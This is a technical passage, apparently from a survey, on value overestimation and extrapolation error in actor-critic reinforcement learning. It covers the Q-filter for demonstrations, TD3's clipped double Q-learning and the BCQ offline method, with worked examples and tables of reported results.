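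These scores support the method more strongly than the explanation. Gao and colleagues call their analysis intuitive, and they judged the critics by driving performance, without reporting the values of unseen actions. Their derivation requires a correction for the difference between the demonstrator's choices and the policy's, but they left it out because the learner scored higher without it. The method also sums over every action, which is easy with nine actions but much harder for an arm whose action is four continuous numbers.

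Nair and colleagues' critic is less exposed to this problem because it also trains on the arm's own attempts, including failures. But the Q-filter uses the critic from the start of training, when there are few such attempts.

### Later criticisms of the comparison

Several later papers attribute weaknesses in the Q-filter to critic error. They all infer this error from the learner's performance or from how often the filter opened, rather than measuring it by comparing the critic's ratings with the returns the actions earned.

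Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019) give the most detailed criticism of the filter in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*. They used hand-written controllers, which could supply an action in any state, instead of recordings. They argue that the filter compares two nearly equal values, one for the demonstrator's action and one for the learner's. Each action lasts only a fraction of a second, and the critic evaluates both as if the learner took over afterwards. If the reward changes only at the goal, the two actions usually earn the same immediate reward too.

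In the lifting task of Nair and colleagues, values range over 50 points. Reaching the target after 40 steps is worth about −27.7, and after 41 steps about −28.2, so a demonstrated action that saves a whole step is worth only about 0.45 more. If the critic overrates the learner's action by half a point more than the demonstrator's, the filter rejects the demonstrated action even though it is better.

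Bøhn and colleagues add that the actor quickly learns to exploit a critic that has not yet converged, so the actor appears to offer better actions than the controller, "most times erroneously". They recorded how often the original filter opened. The share was low at first, when imitation should be most useful, and later settled between 0.3 and 0.5. This happened even in the lifting task, where the controller could reach every goal in the test set. The learner therefore often ignored a capable controller, but it is unclear from these figures how many of those overrides were wrong, because a single action from the controller may be no better than the learner's if the learner then takes over.

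Their solution is to give the controller its own critic, Q̂_G, trained on the controller's behaviour and then frozen. The filter opens when

Q̂_G(s,a_G) > Q̂(s,π(s)),

where a_G is the controller's action. This compares what the controller would achieve over the rest of the task with what the learner would achieve, so the gap is usually much larger than the effect of one action. The frozen critic is also safe from the actor's search for high ratings, although the learner's side of the comparison is not.

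With this filter, the learner imitated the perfect lifting controller much more often and succeeded at the task considerably more often. In pushing and sliding, the two filters ended up performing equally well. To test whether part of the advantage came from starting the learner's critic as a copy of Q̂_G, Bøhn and colleagues gave the original filter the same start, but it barely improved. When they removed imitation from their own method, its performance fell significantly. These results support their claim that the better comparison accounted for much of the gain.

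Bøhn and colleagues acknowledge that the new comparison has its own weakness. If the controller achieves more over a whole attempt, it is unclear which of its actions deserves the credit, yet the learner copies only the current one. For example, the edge grip from the first section has a high value for the demonstrator, but a learner who copies it will usually drop the block.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, made a smaller change. Their filter stays open until the learner's action leads by a margin:

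Q̂(s,a_D) > Q̂(s,π(s)) − ε|Q̂(s,π(s))|,

where a_D is the demonstrated action and ε sets the tolerance. They used 0.02 in most simulations and 0.1 on a real robot. For the two grips rated at −27 and −26, a tolerance of 0.02 forgives a lead of 0.52, so the filter still closes. A tolerance of 0.1 forgives 2.6 and keeps it open.

In a simulated block-pushing task with 120 human demonstrations, Rigter and colleagues found that learning was slower with ε set to zero, because the filter discarded most of the demonstrated experience. Critic error is only one possible reason it discarded so much. A tolerance also delays good overrides, and Rigter and colleagues suggest starting with a large ε and reducing it over time. The margin also depends on how the designer defines the reward. With the reward of Nair and colleagues, ratings approach zero near the target, and the margin almost vanishes there.

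In *SCAPE*, Kim, Niekum and Deshpande (2021) taught robots to handle fragile objects from demonstrations that ignored fragility. They say that overestimation makes it hard to infer small differences between policies from their Q-values, but they cite the Double DQN paper for this instead of measuring it. Overestimation distorts the comparison only if it differs between the two actions, as the first section's table showed. They also say that switching imitation on and off makes the actor's gradients oscillate. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) later compared the filter with smoother rules based on ensembles of critics.

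Despite these complaints, Kim and colleagues kept the filter because, in their experiments, the robot trained without it copied the demonstrators' hard grip and consistently broke the object during practice. With the filter, the robot learned to avoid that grip, so the critic was right to override the demonstrations in this case.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023) report the least favourable result for the Q-filter in *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations*. Their method imitates a cloned policy with a weight that decreases steadily during training. When they replaced this schedule with a Q-filter on three simulated walking and running tasks, total reward was lower on all three.

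| Task | Falling weight | Q-filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,704 | 1,810 | −62% |
| HalfCheetah | 7,602 | 1,631 | −79% |
| Walker2d | 4,065 | 3,156 | −22% |

An earlier account of the same experiment, *Improving Learning from Demonstrations by Learning from Experience* (2021), reports the loss as about 20% for both Ant and Walker2d, but that figure doesn't match the paper's own scores for Ant.

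Liu and colleagues suggest that performance may have dropped because the filter has no smooth transition, or because the critic misjudges actions early in training, which weakens the cloned policy's guidance. They did not test the two explanations separately. On HalfCheetah, the filtered learner scored 1,631, close to the demonstrations' average of 1,946, so it may have imitated too much. This score is hard to explain by a filter that closed too soon, because that would have left the learner with ordinary reinforcement learning, which scored 5,102 on this task without demonstrations.

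## Overestimation in actor-critic learning, 2018

Bøhn and colleagues complained that an actor exploits a critic that has not yet converged. The early work on maximization bias doesn't establish this, because it concerned learners that compare a list of actions and take the one rated highest. A robot arm's actor instead shifts a single action gradually towards higher ratings. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that, under certain conditions, overestimation persists even when the algorithm contains no explicit maximum. They also measured it in simulated robots and designed an algorithm called TD3 to limit it.

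### A proof for actors that take small steps

The proof concerns an actor that outputs exactly one action per state, as in DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), the algorithm that TD3 modifies. Start from a policy π with weights φ, and consider two ways to update it. One follows the slope of the learned critic Q̂, and the other follows the slope of the true value Q, which no learner knows:

φ_approx = φ + (α/Z₁) E[∇_φ π(s) ∇_a Q̂(s,a)]

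φ_true = φ + (α/Z₂) E[∇_φ π(s) ∇_a Q(s,a)]

The gradient ∇_a, evaluated at the actor's current action, gives the direction in which to change that action, and ∇_φ π(s) converts this into a change of weights. E is an average over the states the policy visits. The step size is α, and Z₁ and Z₂ scale the gradients so that both steps have the same length. The resulting policies are π_approx and π_true.

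If the step is small enough, no other step of the same length achieves more than one along the gradient. Following the critic's slope therefore raises the critic's ratings at least as much as following the true slope does:

E[Q̂(s,π_approx(s))] ≥ E[Q̂(s,π_true(s))].

For the same reason, following the true slope does at least as well in true value:

E[Q(s,π_true(s))] ≥ E[Q(s,π_approx(s))].

An assumption joins the two statements. On average, the critic must not underestimate the actions of π_true:

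E[Q̂(s,π_true(s))] ≥ E[Q(s,π_true(s))].

Put in order, the three inequalities run from the critic's rating of π_approx down to its true value, so

E[Q̂(s,π_approx(s))] ≥ E[Q(s,π_approx(s))].

The critic overestimates the value of the policy trained on its own slope. Suppose π_true leads to grips worth −28 on average, and the critic estimates their value correctly. The policy trained on the critic's slope leads instead to grips that the critic estimates at −27.6 but that are worth −28.5. The overestimate is 0.9, because the estimate is 0.4 above −28 and the true value is 0.5 below it.

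The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. If the critic had underestimated π_true by more than 0.9 in this example, it would have underestimated π_approx too, so a deliberately pessimistic critic can avoid overestimation. The proof also doesn't establish how large the bias is, and it concerns an average over states, so the critic may still underrate the actor's action in some states. "True value" here means the return from taking the new policy's action once and then continuing with the old policy. If the two steps differ in length, Fujimoto and colleagues need the stronger assumption that the critic is right on average for every policy on the way from π towards π_true.

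Even a small overestimate can grow. The critic assigns too high a value to a poor action, the actor moves towards that action, and the next targets include the inflated value.

### Measuring the bias, and two corrections that fell short

To test whether the critic overestimates in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. During training, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy from states in the replay buffer. The estimates were clearly too high in both tasks.

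These results were published as curves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, later reported that DDPG's estimates on the same tasks were too high by 315 in Hopper and 391 in Walker2d at the end of training. For scale, a robot that earned 3 points at every step forever would have a discounted return of 300 at γ = 0.99.

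The obvious remedy, adapting Double DQN, left about as much overestimation as before. In this adaptation, the current actor chooses the next action and the target critic scores it. Because the actor changes slowly, the current and target networks stay too similar for one to correct the other's errors.

Fujimoto and colleagues then went back to the older idea of two separate estimates, with two actors and two critics. Actor π₁ trains on critic Q̂₁, and π₂ on Q̂₂, but each critic's target takes its value from the other critic:

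y₁ = r + γQ̂₂′(s′,π₁(s′)),  y₂ = r + γQ̂₁′(s′,π₂(s′)),

where the prime on Q̂ marks a target network. This reduced the overestimation without removing it. The critics learn from each other's values and draw on the same replay buffer, so they aren't independent. In some states Q̂₂ rates π₁'s action even higher than Q̂₁ does. Since Q̂₁ is usually too high already, swapping critics there makes the target worse.

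### Taking the lower of two estimates

Their solution, *clipped double Q-learning*, uses whichever of the two estimates is lower:

y = r + γ min(Q̂₁′(s′,a′), Q̂₂′(s′,a′)).

To save computation, TD3 trains a single actor on Q̂₁ and gives both critics the same target, which uses the smaller of Q̂₁′ and Q̂₂′. An ordinary learner would use Q̂₁′ alone, so TD3's target is lower when Q̂₂′ is below Q̂₁′ and the same otherwise. Taking the minimum therefore cannot add overestimation to the ordinary target.

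Using the lower of two critics' estimates can cause underestimation. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Tran, Canh and colleagues (2026) derive the same scaling in *Hybrid TD3* for a policy that controls both how a robot arm moves its joints and whether its suction gripper is on.

Fujimoto and colleagues argue that underestimation is far preferable to overestimation because the actor moves towards overrated actions, whose inflated values then enter later targets. Errors on underrated actions tend not to spread, since the actor avoids those actions. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), underestimation is likely to slow improvement, while overestimation is likely to drive the actor towards actions whose high value is illusory. The minimum of the critics'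 estimates also falls further where their errors vary more, so using it steers the actor towards states with reliable estimates.

This argument works less well if the underrated action happens to be the best one, as in the case that Hu and colleagues described.

### Small errors that add up

TD3 has two further components, which Fujimoto and colleagues justify by following an error through successive steps. Training never makes the critic match its targets exactly. Let δ be the amount by which a rating falls short of its target:

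Q̂(s,a) = r + γE[Q̂(s′,a′)] − δ(s,a).

The rating of the next action has a shortfall of its own, and so does the one after that. Substituting each into the one before gives

Q̂(s_t,a_t) = E[Σ γ^(i−t) (r_i − δ_i)],

where the sum runs over all steps i from the current step t onwards. The critic has learned the expected return minus the discounted sum of all future shortfalls. If every rating exceeds its target by 0.1, then δ is −0.1 throughout, and at γ = 0.99 the total overestimate is 10. If the errors are the same size but their signs are random and independent, they largely cancel, and the total is typically about 0.7. A consistent bias is therefore much more dangerous than noise, and the actor's search for high ratings makes errors consistent.

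The sum of shortfalls includes every state and action the policy would go on to reach, but the learner can check shortfalls only where it has data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a small example about deciding when to replace an engine, in which the data lack one state-action pair. If that pair's value is set ten units too high, the other values can match their targets perfectly and still be wrong by 7.36 to 9.00 units.

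Fujimoto and colleagues also tested how the actor affects the build-up of error. They trained critics on the Hopper task with target networks that moved 100%, 10% or 1% of the way towards the current network at each update. When the policy stayed fixed, the values converged to similar levels at all three speeds. The values diverged wildly only when the actor was learning from the critic and the target network moved quickly.

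TD3 therefore updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so the critic can reduce its error first. It also adds a little random noise to the next action in each target. A grip then gets a high target only if similar grips also have high ratings, which makes it harder for the actor to exploit a narrow peak in the critic's errors.

The table shows each method's average return near the end of training, over ten runs. The methods in the last two rows are TD3 with clipping replaced by one of the earlier corrections.

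| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Two actors and two critics | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN correction | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

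Clipping made the largest difference in three of the four tasks, and in Ant it raised the return almost fivefold. It gave no benefit in HalfCheetah, a running task. When Fujimoto and colleagues added clipping alone to their retuned version of DDPG, the HalfCheetah return fell from 8,401 to 6,470.

### The learner's side of the comparison

When a learner overrides its demonstrator, the proof's first inequality applies only to the learner's action, because the demonstrated action wasn't chosen by following the critic's slope. Suppose all grips near the actor's current one are equally good, but the critic's ratings slope at random. Each action has four numbers, and the slopes along them are independent and normal, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the actor moves its grip by 0.1 in the direction that raises the rating fastest, the rating rises by 0.19 on average, although the grip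 is no better. For a demonstrated grip at the same distance, the average rise is zero. With 24 numbers per action, as for a robot hand with 24 joints, the actor's false gain would average 0.48.

Even with a clipped training target, the learner must still choose which ratings to compare when it decides whether to override. TD3 trains its actor to find actions that Q̂₁ rates highly, so comparing actions by Q̂₁ alone keeps all the overestimation that this search produces. Taking the lower of the two critics' ratings for each action would help when the critics disagree more about the learner's action than the demonstrator's. If their errors have a standard deviation of 2 on the learner's grip and 0.5 on the demonstrator's, taking the minimum lowers the learner's rating by about 1.1 on average and the demonstrator's by about 0.3. A false lead of 1 point for the learner would shrink to about 0.15.

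Taking the minimum of the critics' ratings can also make a wrongful override more likely. During live training, the replay buffer fills with the learner's own recent actions, so a few demonstrations may make up only a small part of it. If the critics then disagree more about the demonstrated action than about the learner's own, the minimum lowers the demonstrated action's rating more.

### Where both critics are wrong

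Taking the lower of two critics' ratings corrects an error only if one critic avoids it. If both critics overrate an untried grip by 4 points, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the lower rating is still 3.4 points too high on average.

The two critics are likely to share errors because they learn from the same transitions and targets, and typically differ only in their random starting weights. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that clipped double Q-learning converges to the correct values if the learner stores each critic's values in a table and tries every action in every state infinitely often. In the proof, each update shrinks the difference between the two tables' values for an action, so the agreement comes from training on that action. Two neural networks may agree on an action absent from the data merely because they generalise in the same way, so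 their agreement is no evidence that their values are correct.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested taking the minimum of the critics' value estimates in offline learning. They started with two critics in Soft Actor-Critic, then added more. The training data came from an expert. On the scale below, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of an expert.

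| Expert data | Behaviour cloning | Two critics | Many critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 91.8 | −0.8 | 105.2 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 0.7 | 110.3 |
| Walker2d | 108.7 | 0.7 | 107.4 |

With two critics, the learner did no better than chance on data from which simple imitation reached expert level. Adding critics fixed this, which is good evidence that bad value estimates had caused the failure. The Hopper tasks needed 200 to 500 critics. If the critics' errors are normally distributed, the lowest of two estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 is about 3 below.

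An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to the slopes of the critics' ratings. If all the critics give a recorded action the same rating, and their ratings change at the same rate in some direction, they also give matching ratings to unrecorded actions in that direction. Taking the minimum then lowers the ratings of those actions very little, however many critics there are. Adding a penalty for similar slopes cut the number of critics needed for Hopper to fewer than 50. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations, the penalty raised the score from 9.5 to 52.1, compared with 25.8 for cloning.

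The shared target may also undermine the intended caution. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analysed many critics that all train on one pessimistic target, as TD3's two do, but their pessimistic value is the mean rating minus the standard deviation, rather than the minimum. They showed that some of these penalties can become bonuses as they pass from step to step. This happened in 221 of 1,000 simulated runs with simple linear critics. If each critic trains on its own target, and the learner applies the penalty only afterwards, the penalty can't become a bonus. The analysis assumes linear or infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't show how often the problem affects TD3 itself.

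*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) ranks treatments using value estimates from two critics that share part of a network, and the gap between those estimates. The critics score 25 possible treatments, but training supplies targets only for the treatments that clinicians gave. The paper warns against reading the gap as a calibrated measure of uncertainty or as the probability that a treatment is safe.

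### How much correction is too much

The 2018 HalfCheetah results already suggested that some tasks tolerate overestimation. Chen and colleagues compared bias and return in the same four tasks, with five runs each. Positive bias means overestimation.

| Task | DDPG bias | TD3 bias | DDPG return | TD3 return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +428 | −187 | 641 | 3,811 |
| HalfCheetah | +102 | −238 | 9,958 | 10,105 |
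| Hopper | +315 | −23 | 1,712 | 3,197 |
| Walker2d | +391 | −82 | 2,063 | 4,360 |

TD3 replaced overestimation with underestimation in every task. In HalfCheetah, its value estimates were less accurate than DDPG's, and the two algorithms achieved nearly the same return.

Chen and colleagues also built methods with an adjustable degree of pessimism. One of them scored 12,137 in HalfCheetah at its most optimistic setting. Its measured bias there was −47, so it still underestimated, but less than TD3 did. They conclude that overestimation helped, but the result is better evidence for a milder correction. The method also uses two actors, which can improve exploration, so the reduced bias may not explain the whole gain.

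Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, give clearer evidence that pessimism can be harmful. They shrank Soft Actor-Critic's actor to as little as 1% of its usual size and left the critics unchanged. The smaller actors collected worse data, varied their actions less and had lower value estimates. Replacing the minimum of the two critics with their mean or maximum often restored much of the lost performance, and in one hopping task the smaller actor sometimes outperformed a full-sized actor trained with the minimum.

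Stronger pessimism doesn't reliably help. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) varied the number of critics whose minimum was taken during live training and found no improvement on Soft Actor-Critic's published results, whereas An and colleagues got large gains from extra critics on fixed data. Even on fixed data, a correction can be too strong. In *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strengthening a correction to the Q-values first reduced their error and then increased it, apparently because it caused underestimation.

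Despite these results, the correction is still needed. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) reports that performance fell substantially without correcting overestimation. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, notes that overrating unfamiliar actions can encourage useful exploration online, but can also make the critic's weights grow until the network loses its ability to learn. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) tries to avoid both extremes by lowering each target according to the estimated variance of its value.

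The better choice between the minimum and the average of two critics' estimates can depend on the critics' architecture. In *FastTD3* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots and found that the minimum generally worked better when the networks lacked layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo and colleagues added layer normalisation, and the average then worked better. Both studies measured the robots' performance, so neither shows which method would give a fairer comparison between a learner's action and a demonstrator's.

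## Values for actions absent from the data: the BCQ study, 2018 to 2019

Taking the lower of two critics' ratings offers little protection when neither critic has data on an action. Fujimoto and colleagues studied this case in the 2019 paper that named extrapolation error. They trained learners on fixed datasets, or *batches*, with no chance to collect more data. A standard algorithm failed even on a million transitions from an expert. Their algorithm, *Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), avoids the problem by choosing only among actions that resemble those in the data.

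### Three sources of extrapolation error

In the Bellman target, r + γQ̂(s′,a′), the reward r and the next state s′ come from the dataset, but the learner's policy supplies the next action a′. If the data has few or no examples of a′ in s′, the critic has to extrapolate its value, and training then uses that estimate to update the value of the recorded action. Fujimoto and colleagues define extrapolation error as the error introduced by a mismatch between the state-action pairs in the dataset and those the current policy would visit. They attribute it to absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

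Data is absent when no recorded grip resembles the one the policy would choose. Training then does not directly constrain the critic's value for that grip, so the value can be arbitrarily wrong.

Model bias can affect even a recorded action if its outcome is partly random. Suppose a grip holds the block one time in ten, and the dataset has a single attempt, which succeeded. A critic trained on this data will treat the grip as reliable. In general, only unlimited data would guarantee that the proportions of recorded outcomes match the true probabilities.

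Training mismatch arises because the critic trains on transitions drawn uniformly from the dataset, so it fits common state-action pairs best. If the policy often selects pairs that are rare in the data, the critic may be least accurate for the pairs that matter most to the policy's performance. Giving those rare transitions more weight can help, but it cannot make up for transitions missing from the dataset.

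### A million transitions without practice

Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 modifies, on the one-legged Hopper robot. In each experiment, one DDPG agent collected the data, and a second, with different starting weights, learned from that data and acted in the simulator only when tested. Every experiment used a million transitions and five random seeds. The noise in the table is the standard deviation of the random changes to the collecting agent's actions.

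| Experiment | Source of the data | Noise | Result for the second learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything the collector did during its training | 0.5 | Performed much worse than the collector, with unstable values |
| Concurrent | The collector's replay buffer, shared while both learned | 0.1 | Performed much worse in every trial, with diverging values |
| Imitation | A fully trained expert | None reported | Failed to learn, with rapidly diverging values |

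The concurrent result is surprising because the collector's values stayed stable while the second learner's diverged, even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. When the collector overrates an action, it tends to try that action, and the worse-than-expected result enters the buffer. The second learner may overrate different actions, which the collector is not especially likely to try.

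*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) repeated the concurrent experiment with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, and the passive learner again generally failed. The two networks' values were similar for the actions the active learner usually took, but differed more for other actions. After 100 million steps, the networks' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew with training.

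Bootstrapping explains only part of this failure. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active network's targets, it no longer overestimated relative to the active network, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. They also froze a copy of a trained agent to generate data, then trained the original's value estimates on the copy's recorded returns, without bootstrapping. The estimates became accurate for typical actions but stayed wrong for unusual ones, sometimes too high, and the resulting policy collapsed. They conclude that sparse data and a network that generalises badly from it cause the problem, and that bootstrapping amplifies it. A critic trained on recorded returns, like Wang and Wang's, therefore still has to extrapolate to the values of untried actions.

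The final-buffer result depends more on the choice of algorithm. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) recreated that dataset on three simulated robots and trained both DDPG and TD3 on it. TD3 clearly outperformed offline DDPG and the agent that had collected the data, and did about as well as BCQ. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that, when the data is diverse, extrapolation error may cause only weak learners such as DDPG to fail. TD3's clipped double Q-learning may explain the difference, but they did not test it in isolation, and they also gave TD3 its own learning rate.

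Their objection doesn't apply to the imitation experiment, which they did not repeat. An and colleagues later found that Soft Actor-Critic with two critics did no better than chance on expert data, so the failure on such data isn't specific to DDPG.

### Leaving the expert's actions

The imitation experiment is the closest of the three to learning from good demonstrations. The learner had a million examples of what an expert did, and copying them would have worked well. But it soon began to take actions the expert had not taken, because its critic overestimated their value.

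This fits Gao and colleagues' point that training on good demonstrations can also raise the values of other actions, and the data contain no failures to lower them. Once some of those actions have higher values than the expert's, the actor moves towards them.

Fujimoto and colleagues ran the learner's policy from 100 recorded state-action pairs and found that the critic's values were far higher than the actual returns. This comparison did not show how far the critic preferred the learner's action to the expert's in each state, so the evidence for wrongful overrides is indirect. It is still fairly strong, because the learner abandoned the actions of a much better policy and performed badly.

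The BCQ study also includes an example small enough to check by hand. It uses *kernel-based reinforcement learning*, an older method that estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded uses of the same action, with more weight on similar states. There are two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The only reward is 1 for taking a₁ in s₀, which leads to s₁. The best policy takes a₁ in s₀, then a₀ in s₁ to return to s₀, and repeats. The dataset contains one transition for each of these two steps.

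With γ = 0.9, the method correctly learns that a₁ in s₀ is worth 5.26 and a₀ in s₁ is worth 4.74. To act in s₁, it must also estimate the value of a₁ there, but the data includes a₁ only in s₀. It therefore gives a₁ the same value in s₁, 5.26, although its true value there is 4.26. As a result, the learner chooses a₁ in s₁, stays there and never earns another reward.

A single wrong estimate for one untried action is enough to cause this wrongful override. No random noise is involved, and the critic's values for all the recorded actions are exactly right. The method uses only recorded actions when it computes its training targets, so the wrong estimate never enters them.

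### When an untried action ends the episode

A neural network's value estimates for untried actions are hard to predict, so Fujimoto and colleagues also analysed a learner that stores each value separately in a table. Q-learning on a fixed dataset never updates the table's entry for an untried action, so that entry keeps its initial value. They proved that this learner converges to the correct solution of an altered problem. In this problem, each recorded action leads to its recorded outcomes in the proportions found in the data, while any untried action ends the episode immediately and gives a reward equal to its initial value.

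Suppose a demonstration takes five steps and earns a reward of 1 on the last step, with γ = 0.9. Each state also has one untried action, whose true value is 0. The demonstrated action is worth 1 at the last step, 0.9 at the step before, and so on back to 0.656 at the first. The table shows what the learner converges to if its estimates for the untried actions start at 0.7 or 0.95.

| Step | True value of the demonstrated action | Learned value, untried actions at 0.7 | Learned value, untried actions at 0.95 |
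|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.656, override | 0.855, override |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.855, override |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.855, override |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900, override |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With initial values of 0.7, the learner overrides its demonstrator only at the first step, where 0.7 exceeds 0.656, but that one override loses it the whole reward. With initial values of 0.95, it overrides the demonstrator at the first four steps. The false value also raises the targets for earlier steps. At step 3, the target is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, when it should be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The learner therefore overrates the demonstrated action too, but it still prefers the untried action because the discount keeps the demonstrated action's value below 0.95.

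Further training on the same data would not change these values, because learning settles at them. Longer demonstrations are more vulnerable because their early steps are further from the reward. In a 20-step version, the first demonstrated action has a value of only 0.135, and untried actions that start at 0.2 would have higher values than the demonstrated actions at the first four steps.

Starting all values low enough would prevent these overrides, but how low depends on the reward. An initial value of 0 is low enough in this example, but not in Nair and colleagues' lifting task, where the learner loses a point at every step when the block is away from the target. Every action demonstrated before the block arrives therefore has a value below 0, and a table learner that started at 0 would override the demonstrator at each of those steps. A neural network doesn't keep its initial values,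 because training on recorded actions can also change its values for untried ones.

Fujimoto and colleagues also give an exact formula for the error in the table. For a policy π, let Q be its true value and Q_B the value learned from the batch. They define the error as

ε(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q_B(s,a),

so overestimation is negative here, the reverse of the sign used for e earlier. Let p(s′|s,a) be the true probability of reaching s′, and p_B(s′|s,a) the proportion in the batch. Then

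ε(s,a) = Σ [p(s′|s,a) − p_B(s′|s,a)] · [r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q_B(s′,a′)] + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Σ π(a′|s′) ε(s′,a′),

where the sums run over next states s′ and next actions a′. The part before the plus sign is the error from wrong information about what this action does. The rest is error passed back from the actions that the policy takes next.

In the example with initial values of 0.95, the data correctly records the outcome of the demonstrated action at step 3, so the part before the plus sign is zero. But the learner would follow that action with the untried action at step 4, whose error is −0.95, so the demonstrated action has an error of 0.9 × (−0.95) = −0.855. The learner values the demonstrated action at 0.855 but would earn nothing after taking it.

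Kim and Lee (2025) use the same formula in *Frictional Q-Learning* and note that theoretical limits on extrapolation error grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The theory therefore does little to rule out large errors on long tasks, though actual errors may be far smaller than these limits.

### Why guesses that are right on average still mislead

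The initial values in the five-step example were all too high, but extrapolation error need not be biased upward. Suppose instead that each untried action's initial value is drawn at random between −1 and 1. The true value of these actions is 0, so the errors average zero. At step 4, the demonstrated action is worth 0.9, so the learner overrides it only if some untried action's initial value is above 0.9.

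This happens 5% of the time with one untried action, 37% with nine, and more than 99% with a hundred. The average error is zero in every case, but the learner acts on the highest guess.

A robot's actor searches a continuous range of actions, so it chooses among very many value estimates, though their errors are not fully independent because neighbouring actions tend to have similar ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this selection of overestimated values as the offline counterpart of DQN's overestimation, with the added difficulty that the chosen action may lie outside the data.

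Fujimoto and colleagues note that new experience can correct such guesses in live training, but not when the dataset is fixed.

### Choosing only recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to limit which actions the learner may choose. A policy is *batch-constrained* if, in every state it visits, it takes only actions that the dataset contains for that state. They proved several results about such policies, mostly for *deterministic* problems. In these problems an action in a given state always has the same outcome, so a single recording shows exactly what the action does.

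In a deterministic problem, a policy's value can be learned without extrapolation error, whatever the rewards, if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. Such a policy exists if the starting state is in the data and the batch is *coherent*, meaning that every state the data leads to has a recorded action unless the episode ends there. Complete recordings of attempts always satisfy this condition.

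To find the best such policy, *batch-constrained Q-learning* changes the target to

r + γ max Q̂(s′,a′), over actions a′ with (s′,a′) in the batch.

Batch-constrained Q-learning converges to the best batch-constrained policy if the problem is deterministic, the batch is coherent, and the learning rates and sampling are suitable. From any state in the data, that policy does at least as well as the policy that collected the data. If the learner could try every action in every state infinitely often, the constraint would exclude nothing, and the method would find the best policy overall, as ordinary Q-learning does.

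In the five-step example, the constraint leaves only the demonstrator's action at each step, so the learner copies the demonstrator, and its learned values are correct regardless of the initial values. It would still copy the demonstrator if one of the untried actions were a shortcut. A batch-constrained learner can improve on a demonstrator only if the recordings differ. For example, if two demonstrations pass through the same state, and one reaches it quickly while the other finishes quickly from it, the learner can combine the quick start with the quick finish.

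The guarantee doesn't cover problems with random outcomes, where a recorded action may have turned out well by luck. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, built small problems of this kind in which batch-constrained Q-learning often failed. Letting it exclude actions that the data-collecting policy rarely chose in a given state didn't help when the state itself was rare. If a state appears only once in the data, the action taken there makes up 100% of the choices in that state. In one of these problems, more data at first made failure more common because rare events began to appear, and the method recovered only once the data contained enough of them to show their true value.

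### How BCQ works

A robot with continuous measurements almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a rule that allows only actions recorded in that state would almost always leave it with no allowed action. BCQ replaces that rule with a learned model of which actions are likely in a given state. Its four main networks are a generative model, a perturbation network and two critics.

The generative model is a *variational autoencoder*. During training, one half compresses a recorded state and action into a short random code, and the other half reconstructs the action from the state and the code. After training, the model can use random codes to generate a variety of actions for a new state, similar to those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues kept each number in the code between −0.5 and 0.5 so that the generated actions would stay close to those in the data.

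To choose an action, BCQ draws ten candidates from this model. The perturbation network adjusts each candidate by at most Φ in each dimension to raise the critic's rating. The robot then carries out the candidate that the first critic rates highest.

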